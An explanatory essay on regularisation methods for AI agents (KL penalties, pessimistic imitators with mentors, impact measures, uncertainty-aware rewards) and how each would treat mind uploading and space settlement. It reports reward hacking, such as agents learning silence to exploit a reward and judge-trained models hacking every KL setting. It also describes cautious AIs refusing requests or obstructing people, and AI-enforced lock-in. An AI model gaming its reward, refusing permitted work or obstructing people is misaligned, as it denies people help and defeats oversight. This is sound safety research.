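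With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the agent repeatedly collected half a point. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but Mixtral itself then predicted more silence, so continuing it used almost none of the rest. Agents with 10 nats did this less reliably. Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared the transcripts and preferred Mixtral's own teaching to that of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and to that of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

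A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the reference policy does once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a shy student with silence. When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as common as before with 10 nats, and more common with 20.

Before settling on a budget, the researchers tried the usual method, a fixed penalty for departing from the reference at each token (a word or part of one). They couldn't find a weight that worked. A low penalty no longer restrained the agent once it had found a high-scoring exploit, and a penalty high enough to prevent that also kept the agent from learning.

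The experiment was small, silence is a mild form of misbehaviour, and the theorem concerns an idealised imitator that no computer can run. Still, the agents adopted a simple pattern to which the imitator assigned low probability and kept to it with little further penalty, which is the central step in the argument.

The four researchers would replace the imitator with a pessimistic one, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of people assigns. If three models put the chance of an action at 30%, 20% and 0%, the pessimistic imitator puts it at 0%, and no finite budget allows the agent to take that action. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the chance that the imitator asks for help. If the true description of the people is among the plausible models, staying close to this imitator restricts the agent at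 least as much as staying close to the people themselves.

They ran no experiment on the remedy, because nobody yet knew a practical way to calculate it. They also conceded that it could hold back a superhuman intelligence, and claimed only a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". This directly answers the charge that a cautious agent is useless, but is weaker against the argument from competition, because a decently superhuman defender could still lose to a stronger, unrestrained AI.

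### Reasoning models with a looser penalty

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Some developers have found the KL penalty too restrictive for these models and dropped it. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that omits the penalty on the grounds that a reasoning model moves far from its starting point anyway. *UloRL* (2025) takes the same approach.

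On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the DAPO model scored 50. An earlier DeepSeek model with the same starting point had scored 47 after twice as many training steps. A basic version of the DAPO method scored 30, and the developers credit five changes for the 20-point gain. The largest improvement, 8 points, came from leaving out problems that the model always got right or always got wrong. Dropping the KL penalty isn't one of the five changes, so these results don't show its effect on the score.

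DAPO also needs the penalty less than chatbot training does. It rewards the model by checking its final answer against the known one, so the model has no learned reward to exploit, although it could still reach a right answer through bad reasoning.

Two direct comparisons gave mixed results. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty made relatively little difference to a small model's scores. In *APO* (2025), a model that reasons about images learned faster without the penalty and was ahead for most of the training, but then began to decline while the penalised version kept improving. The penalised version also did better on general tests because it lost less of its earlier knowledge.

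Another option is to keep the penalty and move the reference policy. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small NVIDIA model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They kept a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.0001 because it stabilised training and kept the model's answers varied. As the model moved away from its starting point, even this small penalty could come to dominate and slow learning, so they periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the same reason for resets in a system called ProRL, and reports that standard training stalls after a few hundred steps.

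When Liu and colleagues continued their first run without a reset, the model's scores on a programming test fell sharply. The scores recovered after a reset. Over the whole programme, scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the resets coincided with new data or settings, so these gains can't be attributed to the resets alone. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers in the required format.

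Resets also reduce the penalty for large departures. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of taking some action. Taking it every time would incur a penalty of 13.8 nats against the original reference. If the developers reset the reference when the chance reaches one in ten thousand, and again at one in a hundred, the penalty is 4.6 nats in the last stage and almost zero in the earlier ones. The lower penalty helps good ideas and exploits equally. Liu and colleagues decided when to reset by watching test scores, which are a fair guide in mathematics but won't reveal a change that nobody tests for.

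When a model's reward comes from a less reliable source, the penalty has more to prevent and doesn't always succeed. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) covers methods that reward a model for signs of its own certainty. A small KL penalty slowed both the rise in certainty and the loss of variety in the model's answers, and it moderately reduced the eventual collapse in a smaller model.

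*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a clearer failure. The researchers trained a model to get high scores from a judge, which was a second language model. They tried KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as no penalty. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every setting. In Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot experiment, by contrast, a KL penalty raised the intended score from 9.16 to 16.81. Laidlaw and colleagues had searched for the best weight, so perhaps a heavier penalty would also have reduced reward hacking in the judge experiment, while preventing some legitimate improvement.

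### Deductions for uncertain rewards

A penalty on disagreement between reward models should penalise new ideas less than a KL penalty does. If every model in an ensemble gives an unusual answer the same high score, the deduction is zero, no matter how rarely the reference policy would have written that answer. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes how researchers have proposed ensembles for RLHF since at least 2023, along with other estimates that deliberately err on the low side.

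*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives the reason for taking the lowest score in the ensemble: the agent doesn't get an inflated reward as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. But a good answer also gets a low score if even one model underrates it. Adding more models makes it more likely both that inflated rewards are avoided and that good answers are underrated.

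Newer proposals train a single reward model to output a range of possible scores, which Hahami and colleagues argue should replace the single score that RLHF normally uses. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) subtracts a weighted uncertainty from each reward, and calculates that uncertainty by comparing the answer's possible scores with those of other recent answers. The comparison group therefore changes as the model producing them changes, like a reference distribution that designers keep updating.

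An agent learning from a fixed dataset needs similar caution because it can't collect the experience it lacks. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a pessimistic objective based on the answers used to fine-tune a language model before its reward training. The objective describes each answer by a list of numbers, or features, and penalises an answer that moves far in a direction where the fine-tuning data varied little. If one feature had a standard deviation of 1 in that data and another had a standard deviation of 0.1, moving one unit along the first would add a penalty of 1, while the same move along the second would add 10. An answer can therefore be new without much penalty if it differs from the data in ways the data already varied.

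Pessimism about a fixed dataset can go too far, as with the walking robot that kept to well-known regions when its penalty weight was doubled. Even when pessimism works, its success doesn't settle whether a penalty can correct a faulty reward. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that learning from a fixed dataset is usually hard because the data cover too few situations. In their own experiments, the agent could visit any situation, but the reward was wrong. They left open whether methods for the first problem would solve the second.

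### Agents that could stop other people's changes

All these penalties restrain what a model does or writes during training, and none of the experiments tests an agent that could stop a change like uploading. The traffic and pandemic agents can obstruct people, but the simulated people follow fixed rules and never introduce anything new. SafeLife is a closer test, because agents with a starting-state penalty destroyed new growth there.

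This gap matters most for the penalty on visited states, which preserved the most useful work in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments. They compare the agent's states with those from fresh runs of the reference policy in the same simulator. If a simulated town would build a new machine unless the agent stopped it, the machine would also appear in the reference runs, so the agent would gain little by stopping it. Outside a simulator, designers might have only old records to compare against. The machine wouldn't appear in those, so the agent would gain by preventing it.

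Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between penalising actions and penalising states to start to matter for language models as developers train them to use tools and work over many turns. Those agents will have a greater need for a penalty on states and more ways to interfere with other people.

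## What each design would do about mind uploading and space settlement

The table shows how each design would probably treat mind uploading and space settlement. There are no direct tests, so it relies on each design's formula and the small worlds where researchers have tried it. It assumes that the change would be good for people, that the AI rates it correctly, and that the AI is capable enough to make a difference. "Inferred" marks a cell based only on reasoning about the design, with no published proof, example or test.

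| Design | People go ahead unaided | People ask the AI for help | The AI would have to propose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty penalty on states of the world | Obstructs them if that is cheap | Refuses | Keeps quiet (inferred) |
| Pessimism with a mentor | May delay them by ordinary means, then accepts the result (inferred) | Leaves the first step to the mentor, then helps | Leaves the proposal to the mentor (inferred) |
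| Impact measure with an inaction baseline | Leaves them alone | Refuses, unless designers make an exception | Keeps quiet |
| AUP | Leaves them alone | Helps if its own abilities hardly change (inferred) | May propose it (inferred) |
| Caution that shrinks with learning | May delay them until trials are over (inferred) | Runs trials, then helps if they go well | Proposes trials (inferred) |

An AI with a novelty penalty on states of the world refuses requests that would lead to unfamiliar outcomes, for the same reason that the lava robot would avoid a pot of gold. It also has a reason to withhold good ideas, because people might act on them. The closest experimental evidence that such an AI would obstruct people comes from Wainwright and Eckersley's SafeLife agents.

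It would be hard to use examples to teach the AI to avoid only its own part in uploading, for a reason Byrnes illustrates with deception. If an AI watches labelled videos in which Alice deceives Bob, it may learn to dislike deception by anybody, even though its designers only wanted the AI itself to be honest. Byrnes would congratulate the owner of an AI that dislikes being deceptive, but would urge the owner of one that dislikes other people's deception to shut it down before it escapes control. An AI that learned caution about uploading from similar videos could end up opposing everyone's uploads.

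If β is high enough, Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent probably leaves the first upload to its mentor and can help with later ones. Making a persuasive proposal for uploading would also make a first upload likely, so the agent should leave that to the mentor too, if it can foresee this effect. If people work on uploading without its help, it may lodge a planning objection, as it might against the fusion power station, but it can accept uploading once the first upload has gone well.

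An AI with an inaction baseline leaves people alone, just as Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the diner's sushi alone. It won't help people without a special exception, and like the AI in the chemical plant, it doesn't share inventions nobody asked for. It would also refuse a government's request to enforce a ban on uploading, because the ban would change what happens too. This makes it hard for either side in a dispute over uploading to use the AI against the other.

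AUP doesn't penalise an AI for doing nothing, and it penalises helping according to how much the help changes what the AI itself could do. Suppose that if the AI did nothing, it could get 10 points for each of its auxiliary goals. Running a clinic that uploads people might raise this to 10.5, while building a factory on the Moon that obeys the AI might raise it to 30. If λ is 2, the penalties are 1 and 40, so the AI might run the clinic but refuse to build the factory. Writing a proposal changes the AI's abilities very little, unless people respond by giving it laboratories or switching it off.

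An AI whose caution shrinks as it learns can benefit from trials of mind uploading or space settlement, so it has a reason to suggest them. It helps people go ahead once the results are good enough, but until then it may try to delay them.

The refusals in the table may not last. Byrnes expects that if an AI is too cautious to do anything useful, its programmers will reduce its caution until it does. Nobody knows whether the remaining caution would be enough to keep people safe.

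### Settling space in small steps

Space settlement could eventually transform whole planets, but it can begin with a few people at one base. People have lived on space stations for decades, so the first steps are fairly familiar.

Small steps reduce a novelty penalty only if designers keep updating the reference distribution. Suppose full space settlement lies ten standard deviations from today's world. If the penalty is −log p and the distribution is a bell curve, jumping straight there adds 50 to the penalty. If settlement proceeds one standard deviation at a time and designers update the distribution after each step, each step adds 0.5, for a total of 5. If the distribution stays fixed, the settled world's penalty is 50 higher than today's, however slowly people get there.

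Small steps also suit an agent with a mentor. The mentor can take charge of the first base, the first birth on another planet and the first town that grows its own food, and the agent can learn from each. Distance makes this harder, because a radio message takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars and more than four years to reach the nearest other star. An agent building a settlement near that star would wait over eight years for an answer from Earth, so it would need a mentor among the settlers.

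An inaction baseline makes it hard for an AI to help with space settlement even gradually. With the weight and distance from the earlier uploading example, raising the chance of settlement by one percentage point gains 1 point and incurs a penalty of 3. Sixty small jobs of this kind, which together raise the chance from 40% to certainty, incur a penalty of 180 points, the same as one large project would. The AI will design an air filter for a Moon base only if the job earns more than 2 points for some other reason, such as a customer wanting the filter. Charlie Steiner, an AI safety researcher, accepts in *Goodhart* that methods for avoiding large effects can have serious drawbacks if people want to make "renovations to the galaxy".

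Under AUP, the penalty depends on who controls the new equipment. If only the settlers can control the factory on the Moon, building it may hardly change what the AI can do. AUP could therefore permit a settlement that people run but discourage a similar-looking one that the AI runs.

### Whether the upload is the same person

Uploading could begin with one scan and one computer, so a measure of physical change might hardly register it. The difficulty is knowing what has happened to the person.

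A trial can show that an upload remembers its past, recognises its friends and makes the decisions the original person would have made, but not whether it has experiences or is the same person. A faithful copy would say that it felt fine and was still itself even if neither were true. Suppose an AI is 90% sure that uploading preserves the person, and expects a copy to say so 99% of the time whether or not it's true. The AI should still be 90% sure after the copy says so, even if a thousand more copies say the same thing.

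An upload could also have experiences without being the same person as the original. Imagine a scanner that copies a woman's mind without harming her. She gets up and goes home, while the copy wakes in the computer with all her memories. The copy may well have experiences, but she hasn't moved into it. If the scanner had destroyed her body, the copy would be no different. People who think memory and character make someone the same person would then say she had survived, while people who think a person is a living body would say she had died, even if both groups agreed about every test result.

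This doubt limits how far an AI's caution can shrink. Dearnaley's rule takes the average value of a plan and subtracts five standard deviations. Suppose an upload is worth +10 if the person survives and −50 if she doesn't:

| Confidence that she survives | Average | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.0 | 18.0 | −86.0 |
| 99% | 9.4 | 6.0 | −20.4 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

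The AI would have to be about 99.9% sure before it helped with uploading, and it is hard to see what evidence could make it that sure. Trials could still rule out crude scans that lose people's memories. They could settle much more about living in space, because someone who moves to Mars is still the same person and can say if she is miserable there.

None of the other designs resolves the question either. A pessimistic agent's operators would enter a good reward if the upload seemed well, and that reward would refute any model that predicted disaster, even if nobody had survived. If the mentor uploaded herself, the agent would also have to decide whether to keep deferring to the upload. An AUP agent could receive the same penalty of 1 for running the clinic even if every patient died.

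The effect of a novelty penalty on mind uploading depends on what the penalty measures. If it counts living human bodies, the AI could reject an uploading method that works. A penalty that counts messages and purchases could lead the AI to accept a method that kills everyone and leaves only copies, because the copies would keep sending messages and buying things as before.

Asking people may not settle the matter. A commenter on one of Byrnes's essays points out that human instincts don't correct someone who concludes that all minds matter, whatever they run on, or someone who cares only about happy flesh-and-blood humans. An AI that learned from human reactions would therefore get little guidance on which conclusion to adopt.

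### Whether strange futures contain something people would want

Critics of novelty avoidance assume that unfamiliar futures may contain things people would value. Steiner doubts this about the strangest futures. He treats a person as a physical system that observers can model in several ways, such as by inferring her preferences from what she says or from what she chooses. He doesn't think she has a single true set of values.

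The models agree closely enough to be useful in ordinary life, but they conflict in very strange situations. Steiner argues that those situations contain no hidden "indescribable heavenworld". The idea that people have preferences breaks down there, which he considers bad in itself. On this view, an AI has a reason to stay near familiar conditions even if there is no hidden true reward for it to miss.

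He also wants AI systems to learn how people want an AI to interpret them, which could include a wish to avoid situations where the models stop working. In the comments, Steiner says he wouldn't trust his own judgement of a weird situation, especially one that somebody had chosen because it would make him judge strangely. He would trust a well-built AI to look at such situations and avoid them.

This is a good argument for caution where models disagree, but it doesn't apply to everything rare. A town on Mars would be unprecedented, but its people would talk and make choices much as people do now, so the models should still agree about what they want. Models could disagree more about uploads. If an upload made a thousand copies of itself and half of them voted to delete the other half, it would be unclear what the original person wanted. An upload living quietly in a simulated house might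 not cause that problem, though it would still be unclear whether it was the same person.

In 2025, two alignment researchers with conservative beliefs defended familiar limits on different grounds. Their argument starts with family life, where a child can ask for a phone a hundred times and needs only one yes. Once phones are normal at age ten, later parents can hardly refuse. The researchers think many social rules disappear this way, one at a time, though the rules depend on each other. They argue that an AI that tried to remove every source of pain would also remove limits that give discipline and loyalty their value. They oppose futures that belong to uploaded minds and superintelligent machines, where humanity as it has existed no longer shapes history.

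They also think conflict between people's values helps give life meaning, and they want AI to help communities live with disagreement without eliminating it. They reject permanent stasis. An AI that quietly closed an uploading laboratory would serve them badly, because it would end an argument they want people to have among themselves.

A critic replies that communities which keep their old limits will lose resources to those that drop them. He thinks that if AI advances quickly, only a power that controlled the whole world could protect such communities, and conservatives would hardly want that. One of the researchers agrees that the present course of AI development won't preserve their values. They present their proposal as a direction to explore and don't claim to have a workable plan.

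Other people want a future very unlike the present. The commenter who mentioned flesh and bone would like to fill the galaxies with computers simulating civilisations whose members live happy and interesting lives. He accepts that many other goals fit human instincts equally well. Some advocates of social experiment expect a good future to differ from today's system as much as today's differs from feudalism. They want many independent groups to try things out, and an AI that kept society within its current range would prevent this.

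Byrnes observes that the present would be far outside an ancient Egyptian's experience, so an AI with a reference distribution from ancient Egypt would have had reason to prevent modern medicine and the abolition of slavery. A commenter adds that Egyptians might think we live badly because we don't worship Ra. Perhaps they would change their minds after enough reflection, but we would naturally expect them to end up agreeing with us.

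The comparison with the ancient Egyptians is a stronger argument against freezing the world than for transforming it quickly. More than a hundred generations separate us from them, and people had time to adapt to many of the changes or resist them. A powerful AI might bring about equally large changes within one lifetime.

### Whether a delay would end

People who disagree about these futures might still agree to wait, because they could still choose either change later. Nobody could restore bodies after a destructive scan, or easily recall settlers who had left for other stars. The conservative researchers say people shouldn't introduce changes they can't reverse.

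*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from the research organisation Forethought, gives this argument some support. It calls a feature of the future "locked in" once most of the previously possible outcomes have become very unlikely. For example, groups might settle space in different directions and lose any chance of coordinating again. Uploading could also make society harder to change if it allowed people to live indefinitely, because new generations would no longer replace old ones.

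Waiting has downsides too. Someone who dies during a ten-year pause can't use an uploading clinic that opens afterwards. A civilisation that never leaves Earth will end by the time the expanding Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

The argument for delay also assumes that people can end the delay. A ban on uploading that had a 1% chance of ending each year would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. If an AI enforced the ban so well that the annual chance fell to one in a million, the ban would have a 99.9% chance of lasting a thousand years.

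*AGI and Lock-in* argues that enforcement on this scale will become feasible. An institution could store its values in AI minds, or in emulations of human minds, and keep exact copies in many places. It could then start up an unchanged copy to judge each new case. Mind uploading would therefore be one of an institution's best tools for enforcing a rule, including a rule against further uploads.

The institution would also have to keep its AI systems' values from gradually changing. It could reset the systems regularly, or have several judge each case and follow the majority. If each of five systems has an independent 10% chance of judging wrongly, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. Voting doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, so the institution would still have to test them and inspect how they reason.

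Finally, the institution would have to stop people from overthrowing it. If it controlled most of the world's economy, its AI systems could watch anyone who might build a rival power, using few of its resources, and prevent people from escaping its rules by settling space. If it started with enough economic and military power, it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

These claims are about what is feasible, and the report doesn't say that anyone is likely to build such an institution. They also depend on people learning how to give AI systems the goals they intend. If people never do, the report says a future under AI systems with unintended goals is more likely than a return to ordinary human politics.

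The report describes how caution about novelty could lead to a frozen world. A sufficiently conservative institution might keep its AI systems away from any situation where its values gave no clear answer. It could forbid some kinds of philosophy and, in the extreme case, halt technological and social progress altogether. An AI penalised for departures from old data would already have a motive to do this.

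People might also lock in their values without any such penalty. In an exchange with Shah, one commenter predicts that people will ask AI systems to help them stay loyal to their causes, because loyalty earns them status. They could gradually lose the ability to change their minds. Shah doubts that many people would go that far, and he doesn't think it would be terrible if a few did.

A delay is therefore safer if the AI enforcing it has no reason to prolong it. Caution that shrinks with evidence may not be enough for uploading, because trials can't settle whether an upload is the same person. The conservative researchers favour sunset clauses, which end a rule on a fixed date unless people renew it. This would help with uploading because nobody would have to answer that question first. It would fail if the AI could influence the renewal vote and had a reason to prolong the ban.

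### When every choice leads somewhere new

An AI can't stick to the familiar when all its options are unfamiliar. Armstrong imagines an AGI that knows its actions will determine which of two other AGI designs people deploy, both of which will change the world in unfamiliar ways. A commenter on Steiner's essay makes a similar point about technology, arguing that if people want AI systems to invent new things, those systems will sometimes have only options that are unlike the past.

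A novelty penalty can make the AI choose badly. Suppose the first design has a value of 50 and an unfamiliarity of 30, while the second has a value of 10 and an unfamiliarity of 25. With λ at 10, they score −250 and −240. The AI prefers the second design, even though its value is 40 points lower, because it is slightly less unfamiliar. If the AI can block both designs and keep the present world, it will prefer that.

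An AI with an inaction baseline would favour whichever design people would have deployed without it. This keeps the AI from imposing its own choice, but that design might be the more dangerous one. Byrnes's cautious AI would do nothing until a person had examined its reasoning, and people might deploy one of the designs while it waited.

Shah would have the AI behave like a well-motivated personal assistant. It should accurately explain both designs and their consequences to the person in charge and ask her to choose. If it can predict that her answer will depend on the order of its questions, it should ask how she wants it to consult her. If that doesn't settle it, the AI can choose at random or take an average of her possible answers. If there is no time to ask, it should make its best guess about which design she would prefer.

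Shah expects cases that defeat this approach to be rare or to matter little. Uploading might be an exception. If one design would offer everyone a destructive scan and the other would forbid it, the AI could accurately describe the scan, the copy and everything the copy would say, but the person in charge would still have to decide without knowing whether anyone would survive the scan.
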